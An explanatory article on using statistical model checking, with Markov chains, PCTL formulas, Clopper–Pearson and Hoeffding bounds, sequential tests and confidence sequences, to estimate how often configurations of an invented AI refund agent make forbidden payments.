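# Estimating the probability that deployed AI configurations malfunction, by statistical model checking of discrete-time Markov chains

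## Markov chains, runs and the probability of a malfunction

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system with random behaviour does some precisely stated thing. An engineer simulates the system many times, counts the simulations in which the thing happened, and uses the count to calculate an estimate and a bound on its error. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs, protocols and circuits against mathematical specifications. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes applications ranging from hardware to biology and cybersecurity.

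Programs built on large language models behave randomly. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, can take a different sequence of actions each time it runs on the same prompt. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify such systems, therefore recommends probabilistic safety requirements, which keep the probability that an agent violates a policy below some small number instead of requiring that it never does. ProbGuard is the only study in the survey that treats safety as a probability.

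### A refund agent in 24 versions

An online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests. This example and all its numbers are invented. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, asks questions if necessary, and then either pays a refund or declines. The shop can choose among three base models and switch three features on or off: memory of earlier conversations, retrieval of passages from the shop's documents, and wide tool permissions, which give the agent access to more payment and account functions than a routine refund needs. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. A *configuration* is one deployable version, with its base model, prompt, tools, memory and settings all fixed. A *configuration family* is the set of all valid configurations of the system.

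A *malfunction* is a bad event defined precisely enough that every run can be scored as containing it or not. In the shop's case, the malfunction is paying a refund that its policy forbids. A script can check for this in the payment log, provided the policy is clear enough to settle each payment. A vaguer definition, such as "the agent handled the customer badly", would leave scorers disagreeing. Declining a refund that the shop owes is also an error, but it is a different event and would need its own estimate.

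A *run* is one execution from a start state until it ends or reaches the *horizon*, the maximum number of steps. Here a step is one action by the agent and the reply it gets, and the horizon is 40 steps. If a request is still open after 40 steps and no forbidden refund has been paid, the run counts as one without a malfunction. The shop's target is a malfunction probability of at most 1% per run.

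The idea of dividing a system's operation into runs is older than language models. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) points out that even a telephone switch, which operates continuously, can be treated this way. The paper also supplies the term *operational profile* for the distribution of users, tasks and conditions that a system meets in use. For the refund agent, the profile includes the proportions of simple returns, disputed deliveries and customers who lie. The target of "at most 1%" has no definite meaning without a profile, since the same agent may be nearly faultless on simple returns and poor on disputes.

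Musa and Ackerman advised selecting test cases in proportion to the profile. If testers do this strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field for as long as the software stays the same. Testers often depart from the profile, though, by skipping repetitive cases to find faults sooner. In one of Musa and Ackerman's examples, this made the failure rate in testing twice the rate expected in operation. For the refund agent, a test set could overstate the risk if it is full of hostile customers, or understate it if polite colleagues wrote it.

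### A chain with four states

The simplest mathematical model of such a system is a *discrete-time Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The probabilities of leaving or staying in a state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it, which is called the Markov property. "Discrete-time" means that the chain moves in steps. The model doesn't represent real time, as Kwiatkowska and Parker observe in the tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, so a step that takes a second and a step that takes an hour count alike.

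A crude chain for the refund agent has four states. In *working*, the agent has the facts of the case right. In *degraded*, it has something wrong, such as a false delivery date it has accepted, but has not yet paid a refund. A request ends in either *success* or *malfunction*. Each row below gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

| From | to working | to degraded | to success | to malfunction |
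|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| degraded | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| malfunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows describe *absorbing* states. Each leads back to itself with probability 1, so the chain never leaves it. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to the text a language model produces, calls such a state a "terminal state".

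A *path* is a sequence of states that the chain can pass through, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. For example, the path working, working, degraded, working, success has probability 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.0036, or 36 runs in 10,000. Since a run cannot follow two paths of the same length, the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths on which it happens.

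A chain that starts in working cannot malfunction in one step. It can malfunction within two steps only by moving to degraded and then to malfunction, which has probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. With a third step, the chain can also stay in working for one step before taking that path (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.004), or stay in degraded for one extra step along the way (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0015). The total probability of a malfunction within three steps is 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.0015 = 0.0105, or 1.05%.

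Listing paths soon becomes hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with their length. A recursion avoids it. Write w(k) for the probability of a malfunction within k steps from working, and d(k) for the same probability from degraded. Looking one step ahead gives

w(k) = 0.80 · w(k−1) + 0.05 · d(k−1)

d(k) = 0.60 · w(k−1) + 0.30 · d(k−1) + 0.10

with w(0) = d(0) = 0. The 0.15 chance of success drops out of the first line because a finished request can no longer go wrong. Repeating the two lines fills in the table.

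| Steps allowed | Malfunction, starting from working | Malfunction, starting from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.05% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 3.38% | 16.92% |
| 40 | 4.54% | 18.17% |
| no limit | 4.55% | 18.18% |

The last row can be calculated without repeating the equations step by step. With no limit on the number of steps, w(k) and w(k−1) settle to the same number w, and d(k) and d(k−1) settle to the same number d. The first line then gives w = d/4. Substituting this into the second gives d = 0.15d + 0.30d + 0.10, so d = 2/11 and w = 1/22, which is 4.55%. Kwiatkowska and Parker solve a six-state example with linear equations of the same kind. In the refund chain, only about 0.18% of runs from working are still open after 40 steps, so that limit leaves out almost none of the malfunction probability. A configuration that behaved like this chain would miss the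 shop's target by a wide margin, since its probability of malfunction passes 1% at the third step.

The operational profile sets the probability of each start state. If one request in ten starts in degraded because the customer's first message is already misleading, the three-step probability becomes 0.9 × 1.05% + 0.1 × 14.2% = 2.37%. This is more than double the earlier figure, even though the transition probabilities are unchanged.

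*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models the loop in which real agents think, act and observe as a chain with two absorbing states, success and failure. Its main quantity, d-step reliability, is the probability of reaching success within d steps. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that a run has either failed or not yet finished. In the refund chain, three steps after starting in the working state, 37.05% of runs have succeeded, 1.05% have malfunctioned and 61.9% are still in progress. The subtraction gives 62.95%, about sixty times the probability of a malfunction within those three steps.

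### Writing the malfunction as a formula

Verification tools need the requirement in a formal language. The common one for Markov chains is PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson set out in 1994. In the notation of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, the shop's target reads:

`P<=0.01 [ F<=40 "malfunction" ]`

The formula `P<=0.01 [ F<=40 "malfunction" ]` is easiest to read from the inside out. The word in quotation marks is a label on states, and here only the malfunction state has it. `F` stands for "eventually" (or "future"), so `F "malfunction"` is true of a path if the path reaches a state with that label. Adding `<=40` requires this to happen within the first 40 transitions. `P<=0.01` is true in a state if the paths from that state that satisfy the part in brackets have a total probability of at most 0.01.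 PRISM's manual page *The P operator* also describes a form that returns the probability itself instead of true or false. In the four-state chain, `P=? [ F<=3 "malfunction" ]` has the value 0.0105 in the working state and 0.142 in the degraded state.

Properties of this form, in which the chain must reach some set of states within a fixed number of steps, are called *bounded reachability* properties. They cover more malfunctions than they seem to, because an engineer can often label the bad states so that a run malfunctions exactly when it reaches one. When the order of events matters, the operator U ("until") can express it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the example of a rule that an agent must authenticate before it accesses data, and states the probabilistic version as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". With a horizon of 40 steps, this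 becomes `P<0.01 [ !"authenticated" U<=40 "access" ]`, where `!` means "not". The formula in brackets describes a run in which the agent accesses the data within 40 steps and remains unauthenticated until then.

### Computing the answer and counting it

The calculation behind the table is a small case of *exhaustive* probabilistic model checking. A program such as PRISM takes the full set of states with all their transition probabilities and solves for every starting state at once. The answer is exact up to rounding. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, the computation required grows linearly with the size of the formula and polynomially with the number of states.

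Even if computation time grows only polynomially with the number of states, there can be too many states for the算 computation to be practical. A system with ten parts, each of which can be in ten conditions, may have ten billion states. A language-model agent can have far more. For its next step to depend only on the current state, the state must contain everything that affects that step, including the text of the conversation so far. A conversation of 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10 to the power 5,000 forms, too many for any computer to list. The four-state chain avoided this problem only by discarding nearly all of the conversation.

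This growth, the "state space explosion", is a large part of why statistical model checking exists. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) proposed simulating the system and applying a statistical test to the results, which requires only that someone can generate sample runs. The survey *Statistical model checking* (Legay, Lukina and colleagues, 2019) dates the field from 2002. Younes and Simmons were mainly concerned with systems with complicated timing, for which exact methods were missing or impractical. Their later paper, *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, instead emphasized that numerical methods scale poorly with the size of the model.

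Their 2002 test decides whether the probability is above or below a threshold, and the user sets the acceptable risk of each kind of wrong verdict in advance. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that estimates the probability itself to within a chosen error, using a number of runs that can be calculated beforehand. Both methods are useful for the refund agent, because the shop wants to know whether a configuration meets the 1% threshold and, if it fails, whether its probability of malfunction is 1.2% or 12%.

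Hérault and colleagues compared their program, APMC, with PRISM on a standard puzzle. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. A randomised protocol is supposed to guarantee that when somebody is hungry, somebody eventually eats. Both programs checked this guarantee on the same workstation, with 512 megabytes of memory.

| Philosophers | States | PRISM, seconds | APMC, seconds |
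|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 12 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not built | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not built | out of memory | 8,364 |

With up to 20 philosophers, the exhaustive method was faster and gave an exact answer, so there was no reason to sample. Somewhere between 20 and 25, sampling became faster. APMC could handle larger numbers because it stores only one path at a time. The crossover point depends on the machine and the puzzle, and more memory would move it. PRISM handled as many philosophers as it did because it stores models in a compressed form that exploits their regularity, and identical philosophers around a table make a very regular model. Conversations with customers are less regular, so an exhaustive check of the full refund agent would probably fail much earlier than the puzzle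 suggests.

*Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (2025), a study of the communication networks inside processors, used a set of tools that offers both kinds of checking, but relied mainly on the statistical kind because it scales well. The study also notes that models with rare events may need hundreds of thousands of runs before the results are accurate. However many runs are used, the method gives only a statistical guarantee, which Legay and Delahaye (2010) list first among its disadvantages in *Statistical Model Checking*.

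### The sampling procedure

For the refund agent the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a start state from the operational profile, that is, pick a customer request at random in the proportions that the shop expects.
2. Simulate the run step by step until the request ends, a malfunction occurs, or the run reaches step 40.
3. Record 1 if a malfunction occurred and 0 if it did not.
4. After N runs, add up the records and divide by N.

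The estimate of the malfunction probability is the fraction of simulated runs that end in malfunction. Runs of the four-state chain can be simulated by hand with random numbers between 0 and 1. In working, a number below 0.80 means "stay", one from 0.80 to 0.85 means "go to degraded", and anything higher means "success". In degraded, a number below 0.60 means "back to working", one from 0.60 to 0.90 means "stay", and anything higher means "malfunction". Suppose a run starts in working and the numbers drawn are 0.31, 0.83, 0.44 and 0.91. The run stays in working, goes to degraded, returns to working and ends in success, so it scores 0. If the numbers for the next run are 0.82 and 0.95, it goes to degraded and then malfunctions, so it scores 1. Of 1,000 runs starting in working, about 45 should score 1, though another 1,000 might give 38 or 52.

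The step limit keeps the second instruction from going on forever. Younes and Simmons left properties without a time limit out of their logic for this reason. PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* gives the example that ten steps always suffice to decide whether a path reaches a state within ten steps, while there may be paths on which no finite number of steps decides whether the state is eventually reached. PRISM cuts simulated paths off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided on any of them.

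The procedure doesn't use transition probabilities, so the shop can run the real agent against simulated customers and a dummy payment system and score each run without writing down a chain. Legay and Delahaye confirm that the Markov property is unnecessary for estimating the probability of a malfunction, so the refund agent's behavior can depend on any amount of the earlier conversation. The Markov property is needed only when one probability statement is nested inside another, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the agent never enters a state from which the chance of a malfunction exceeds 5%".

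Sampling requires every choice in the system to have a probability, but some choices have none. A fraudster who tries one wording after another until the agent gives in is not drawing from a fixed distribution. Verification researchers call such a choice *nondeterministic*. Exhaustive methods can handle nondeterministic choices by computing the worst case over all ways of making them, but a simulation has to pick one. PRISM's simulator picks uniformly at random and displays a warning, which is justified because nobody selected that uniform distribution as the operational profile. The shop's profile fills the same gap more sensibly by assigning probabilities to kinds of customer. However, the resulting estimate is an average over those customers and does not bound what the most persistent of them can achieve.

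The statistical guarantee on the estimate depends on three assumptions. First, the runs are independent, so once the malfunction probability is known, the outcome of one run gives no information about another's. Second, the property is decidable within the horizon, so every run ends with a definite 0 or 1. Third, the configuration and its operational profile are the same in every test run and in use.

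## What a confidence bound guarantees

If all three assumptions hold, each run of a configuration malfunctions with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The number of malfunctions in N runs then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The shop observes this number and wants to know p.

### What the 95% refers to

An engineer uses a fixed rule to convert the count into a *confidence interval*, a range of values for p. Often only the upper end matters, and the engineer reports a one-sided *confidence bound*, such as "p is at most 0.9%". The *confidence level*, usually 95%, is how often the rule is supposed to produce a range that contains p. Budde and colleagues define *coverage* as the fraction of intervals that would actually contain p if someone repeated the entire procedure endlessly, with fresh runs each time.

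Coverage varies with p, which the shop does not know, so a rule is safe only if its coverage is at least the stated level for every possible value of p. An interval from such a rule is called a *sound interval*. Statisticians write δ for the permitted error rate, so a level of 95% means δ = 0.05.

The 95% in "at most 0.9%, with 95% confidence" describes how the rule that produced the bound performs over many uses, not the chance that this particular bound is right. For example, a rule could depend only on the roll of a twenty-sided die. On a 20, it reports that p is exactly 100%, and on any other number, it reports that p lies between 0% and 100%. This rule has a coverage of at least 95% for every p, so it is sound. But anyone who sees the report knows that the wide range is certainly right and that "exactly 100%" is almost certainly wrong. The same distinction applies to sensible rules,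 though it is less obvious. To work out the chance that one particular bound is right, the shop would need some information about p from outside the runs.

### Runs needed for a given precision

The simplest sound rule rests on a result that Okamoto proved in 1959. It limits how far the observed fraction of malfunctions, written p̂, can stray from p. The probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most

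e^(−2Nε²)

The same limit holds for straying downwards, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this to be no larger than δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) then gives ln(40)/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. Many authors call this formula the Hoeffding bound, after a later and more general inequality. PRISM's manual gives the same formula for its version of APMC, the method of Hérault and colleagues.

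The number of runs required is proportional to 1/ε², so narrowing the range to a tenth of a percentage point either way takes about 1.84 million runs at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs, because the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With a range of one percentage point either way, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence about doubles the number, to 38,005.

The number of runs a bound requires matters in tests of language-model agents, where a run can take minutes and cost money. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, 2026) used Hoeffding bounds to certify which of several actions best rescues an agent after a failed step. With 128 runs per action, they could certify the winner 97.9% of the time if it led by 40 percentage points. When the lead was 6 points, they could certify a winner less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs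 per action.

The bound is a poor fit for the shop. Even if the refund agent completed all 18,445 runs without a malfunction, the upper end of the interval would be 1%, which only just meets the target. The formula has to work for every p, including values near 50%, where the estimate p̂ fluctuates most. The estimate fluctuates far less when p is near 1%, and a better rule can use that.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

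Clopper and Pearson's 1934 rule excludes values of p that would make a count as low or as high as the observed one too unlikely. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 runs malfunction. If p were 1.02%, the probability of 4 or fewer malfunctions would be only 2.5%. Larger values of p would make so low a count even less likely, so the rule excludes them. Similarly, if p were 0.11%, the probability of 4 or more malfunctions would be 2.5%, so the rule excludes all smaller values. The remaining values, from 0.11% to 1.02%, form the 95% interval.

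For x malfunctions in N runs, the general formula is

lower end = B(δ/2; x, N − x + 1)

upper end = B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, N − x)

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, which most statistical software can compute. If x is 0, the lower end is 0, and if x is N, the upper end is 1.

The upper end of the interval falls below the true p only when the count is so low that, under the true p, a count that low or lower has probability below δ/2. All such counts together therefore have probability below δ/2. The same holds for counts that are too high, so the interval misses p with probability at most δ and is therefore sound. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that the name "exact" is a little misleading, because the interval's coverage is higher than the stated level for many values of p. Because counts are whole numbers,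 the probability of a miss cannot always reach δ.

In the worst case, when half of the runs malfunction, the rule requires 9,701 runs to estimate the probability to within one percentage point, while Okamoto's bound requires 18,445. The difference is much larger when the proportion of runs that malfunction is near zero. If 97 of 9,701 runs malfunction, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.81% to 1.22%, about a fifth as wide as in the worst case.

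The shop's target is one-sided, so it can put the whole 5% error probability on the upper end. With 4 malfunctions in 1,000 runs, the one-sided bound is 0.91%, which meets the target that the two-sided interval narrowly misses. The shop has to choose between the bound and the interval before it sees the count. If it switches afterwards to get a more convenient answer, its stated error rate no longer holds.

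### When no run malfunctions

With a count of zero, the one-sided bound needs no beta distribution. A configuration with malfunction probability p gets through N independent runs without a malfunction with probability (1 − p)^N. To certify that p is at most some limit L, the shop needs enough clean runs that a configuration at the limit would rarely produce them:

(1 − L)^N ≤ δ, so N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − L)

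For L = 1% and δ = 0.05, the required number of clean runs, ln(δ) / ln(1 − L), is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, so 299 are enough. For L = 0.01%, it is 29,956. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − L) is close to −L, the number is roughly 3 / L. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten therefore requires about ten times as many runs, all of them clean.

A plan of 299 runs protects the shop from bad configurations, but it's hard on good ones. A configuration with a malfunction probability of 0.5%, half of what the shop permits, gets through 299 runs cleanly only 22% of the time. Even one at 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The shop can be more forgiving if it plans for more runs from the start. At the same confidence level, it can certify 1% with one malfunction in 473 runs, two in 628 or three in 773. (Testing all 24 configurations requires a further correction, because every test adds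 another chance of error.)

### Intervals that miss too often

Many tools and textbooks use other rules. The best known is the Wald interval, which treats the count as if it followed a normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

If no run malfunctions, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, which under this rule would mean, at 95% confidence, that malfunctions are impossible. The table compares the 95% intervals from five rules for two possible results of the shop's test.

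| Rule | 0 of 300 runs malfunction | 4 of 1,000 runs malfunction | Sound for every p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.01% to 0.79% | no |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.16% to 1.02% | no |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 1.52% | 0.12% to 1.06% | no |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.11% to 1.02% | yes |
| Okamoto | 0% to 7.84% | 0% to 4.69% | yes |

The coverage of such a rule for a given p is the total binomial probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. With 300 runs and a true malfunction probability of 1%, the Wald interval ends below 1% whenever the count is 0 or 1, which happens in 19.8% of batches. A few batches with high counts also produce a miss, so coverage is about 80%. Nearly all of the misses make the agent look safer than it is.

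The Wilson interval's errors are less harmful. For 300 runs with one malfunction, its lower end is 0.059%. If the true probability is 0.058%, the interval misses it in every batch with a malfunction, and the coverage is 84%. These misses break the stated guarantee, but they overstate the risk, so they would not lead the shop to release a bad configuration.

According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, some of these rules fall short of their stated confidence level when there are few runs, and others reach it only as an average over all values of p from 0 to 1. The refund agent has a single malfunction probability, probably near zero, so good coverage at p = 40% is irrelevant to it. Meggendorfer and colleagues classed the Wilson interval with continuity correction as sound. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the earlier paper, later moved it to the unsound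 list because its coverage can fall slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1.

Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the true value of p. In exact calculations for 50 runs at a 90% confidence level, the Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never did. Coverage under Okamoto's bound stayed above 98%, so its interval is wider than a 90% level requires.

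Budde and colleagues also looked up the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. Eight of them estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of those do it soundly, three with Okamoto's wasteful bound and two with Clopper–Pearson. Ten can set the number of runs automatically to reach a requested precision, but only two do so soundly, both with Okamoto's bound. PRISM is among the unsound tools in both settings. By default it uses an interval based on Student's t-distribution, and the formula in PRISM's manual multiplies by the estimated variance of the results, so the interval again has zero width when a test produces no malfunctions. A user can avoid this by selecting the APMC method.

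The paper's experiments estimate a different quantity, the average of some amount that builds up during a run, such as messages sent or money spent. The team calculated 5,000 intervals for each of 44 test cases from a public collection of models, using 1,000 runs per interval. The normal interval, the counterpart of Wald's, had measured coverage below 95% in 31 cases. In ten of these the shortfall was too large to attribute to chance, and the lowest coverage was 90.8%.

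In a smaller but more alarming example from the paper, a very large amount occurs with a probability of one in a thousand, and the tester makes 500 runs. The normal interval's coverage is then about 39%, because the large amount never occurs in 61% of such tests. The shop would have this problem if it estimated its average loss from forbidden refunds and most of that loss came from a few huge payments. If refunds have a known maximum, sound methods exist, and Budde and colleagues recommend one based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. On their test cases, its intervals were narrower than Hoeffding's by an average factor of 1.72.

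### Testing against the 1% threshold

If the shop only wants to know whether a configuration meets the target, it can apply a *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, instead of estimating the probability. The test checks the result after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

No practical number of runs can distinguish a malfunction probability of 0.999% from one of 1.001%. The tester therefore chooses an *indifference region*, a range of probabilities in which either verdict is acceptable. PRISM centres this region on the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and a half-width of 0.5 percentage points, the region would run from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the test would not guarantee rejecting a configuration that malfunctions with probability 1.2%. If the probability must not exceed 1%, the region should lie below that limit, for example from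 0.5% to 1%.

The tester also chooses two error rates, both 5% in this example. The first, α, is the maximum permitted probability of accepting a configuration whose malfunction probability is 1% or more. The second, β, is the maximum permitted probability of rejecting a configuration whose malfunction probability is 0.5% or less.

After each run, the test updates the ratio

(probability of the results so far if p = 0.5%) / (probability of the results so far if p = 1%)

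The ratio starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.00505, and a malfunction multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5. The shop accepts the configuration when the ratio reaches 1/α = 20, rejects it when the ratio falls to β = 0.05, and otherwise keeps testing. In the following trace, the malfunctions occur at runs 201 and 501.

| Run | Malfunctions so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
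| 200 | 0 | 2.74 | continue |
| 201 | 1 | 1.37 | continue |
| 500 | 1 | 6.18 | continue |
| 501 | 2 | 3.09 | continue |
| 871 | 2 | 19.92 | continue |
| 872 | 2 | 20.02 | accept |

Each malfunction cancels the evidence from about 138 clean runs. With no malfunctions, the test would have accepted the configuration at run 595. It rejects a configuration as bad as the four-state chain much sooner. With malfunctions at runs 15, 40, 52, 81 and 95, for example, the ratio drops to 0.049 at run 95 and the test ends in rejection.

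If p is exactly 1%, a run multiplies the ratio on average by 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game and never goes into debt. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If p is above 1%, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. The limit of 20 therefore keeps the chance of accepting a bad configuration to at most 1 in 20. Inverting the ratio gives the same guarantee against rejecting a good configuration.

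Textbooks and software often use Wald's approximate limits instead, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), which here are 19 and 0.053. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, stress that these limits do not guarantee both error rates. They guarantee only that the two rates add up to no more than α + β. In an example that Legay and Delahaye give, with intended rates of 20% and 10%, the limits guarantee only 22.2% and 12.5%, although in 10,000 simulated tests the actual rates were 17.5% and 8.2%. For the refund agent, the guaranteed limit of 20 costs about ten more clean runs than the approximate 19, so there is little reason to settle for the approximation. (Anyone who programs the test from Legay and Delahaye's overview should swap its two verdicts, which appear there the wrong way round.)

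The sequential test gives the shop an answer in fewer runs on average. A plan with a fixed number of runs and the same two error rates needs about 3,140 runs, and accepts the configuration if at most 22 of them malfunction. The sequential test takes roughly 1,800 runs on average for a configuration at 0.5%, and about 700 for one at 0.1%. It takes longest when p lies inside the indifference region. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, if the test's limits are calculated exactly, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average at either edge of the region. The test only accepts or rejects, so a shop that also wants to know how often a rejected configuration malfunctions needs an interval.

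### Stopping when the result looks good

The sequential test can be checked after every result because its limits account for repeated checking. Ordinary confidence intervals don't, so their guarantee fails when they are used in the most natural way, which is to recompute the interval after each result and decide whether to stop.

Suppose the shop plans 299 runs and sees one malfunction. A configuration would also pass with one malfunction in 473 runs, so the team adds 174 runs. If a second malfunction occurs, the team extends the test to 628 runs, and if a third occurs, to 773. Each of the four plans is sound on its own, but combining them gives a configuration just above the 1% limit several chances to pass. Its probability of passing is 5.0% with 299 runs alone, 7.6% with one possible extension, and 10.7% with all three, more than double the stated error rate.

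Stopping when the interval is narrow enough causes the same kind of problem, even though the tester is not aiming for a pass, because the interval's width depends on the number of malfunctions. Say the shop recalculates the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval after each run and stops once it is no more than one percentage point wide. With no malfunctions, it stops at run 368. With one, it has to continue to about run 550. Tests that happen to start well therefore stop before later runs can correct the estimate, while the others continue. When Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of this procedure for a 90% level and a precision of ±5 percentage points, it fell below 90% for some values of p. In their experiments with averages, the same type of procedure using the normal interval had coverage as low as 72.3% at a nominal level of 95%.

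In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that an ordinary interval recalculated forever can be certain to miss p at some point. This holds for all the usual rules, including Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding, at some values of p and sufficiently small error rates δ. By the law of the iterated logarithm, as runs accumulate, the observed fraction keeps straying slightly further from p, relative to the interval's shrinking width, than it ever has before.

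The simplest solution is to set the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues recommend calculating it from Clopper–Pearson's worst case, which gives the 9,701 runs mentioned above. That is more than needed when malfunctions are rare, so they also describe a two-step version. The tester uses part of the permitted error for a rough first interval, then calculates from that interval how many runs the rest of the test needs. Neither method lets the shop check the results whenever it likes.

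### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run. The probability that *all* of them contain p is at least 95%. With ordinary intervals, the 95% guarantee applies only to each number of runs taken separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as moving the words "for all" inside the probability statement. If all the intervals contain p, so does the one at which the tester stops, so the guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping.

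The easiest way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error probability among the looks at the data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates claims about the inner workings of neural networks, allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at run n. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these allowances add up to δ. Hoeffding's bound with each run's allowance then gives the interval for that run. After 18,445 runs, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either way instead of one, and narrowing it to one point takes about 139,000 runs.

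Dividing the error in this way treats each look as a new experiment, although the intervals after runs 1,000 and 1,001 use almost the same data. Better constructions invert the gambling argument. For every candidate value q, a hypothetical gambler bets against the claim that p equals q, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Once this gambler's money has grown by a factor of 1/δ, q is permanently discarded. The remaining values form the interval. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true value is never discarded is at least 1 − δ.

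The gambler needs some way of predicting the next run. In one version that Kueffner and colleagues tested, the gambler starts from a uniform distribution over all values of p and updates it with the results. The shop then needs 984 clean runs to exclude malfunction probabilities of 1% and above, compared with 299 under the fixed plan and 595 under the sequential test, where the two values of p to separate are chosen in advance. But the shop can check the results after every run, continue after a malfunction and stop for any reason, and the interval remains valid as long as p stays the same.

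*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of stopping to a language model. The method samples answers to a prompt, scores each as a violation or not, and stops when the interval for the violation rate is entirely above or entirely below the permitted rate.

### The 50-fold saving

Kueffner and colleagues developed their sequences for *Markov decision processes*. These are Markov chains in which somebody picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. The task is to find the probability of reaching a goal under the best choice of actions when the transition probabilities are unknown. The usual algorithm samples some paths, calculates a confidence interval for every transition probability, and uses these intervals to calculate a range for the answer. If the range is too wide,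 it collects more samples and repeats the calculation.

This is another case of optional stopping. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier papers on the problem used the full permitted error at every repetition, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. They cite six such papers. The only exception they knew of was a method from 2019, but its published program had a bug and did not divide the error properly. The practical effect may be small, because the existing programs use the Hoeffding bound, which is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the programs reliably gave wrong answers.

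The experiments used the corrected 2019 method as the baseline. On average, it needed 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, which is where the paper gets its headline figure of a 50-fold saving. The best single new method needed 1.3 times as many on average, so its advantage over the baseline is closer to 38-fold. A large part of the gain does not require confidence sequences. The older sample-and-repeat scheme needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method when it used Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better schedule for dividing the error.

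The shop should not expect this saving. Its configurations are chains with no choices left open, and it estimates a single probability from complete runs, so it has no error probability to divide among thousands of transitions and no actions to concentrate its sampling on. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval for a single probability is generally narrower than a confidence sequence when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

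### Bayesian intervals

With a Bayesian *credible interval*, unlike a confidence interval, the tester can say how likely p is to lie in that particular range. The tester starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about p before the first run, and updates it with the results of the runs.

If the prior gives equal weight to all values of p from 0 to 1, there is a 95% probability that p is at most 1% after 298 runs with no malfunctions. This is almost the same number of runs as before, but it depends on the prior. A tester who has seen similar agents might choose a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, whose average is 1%, and would need only 200 clean runs. Someone whose prior ruled out all values below 1% would never accept the agent, however many clean runs followed.

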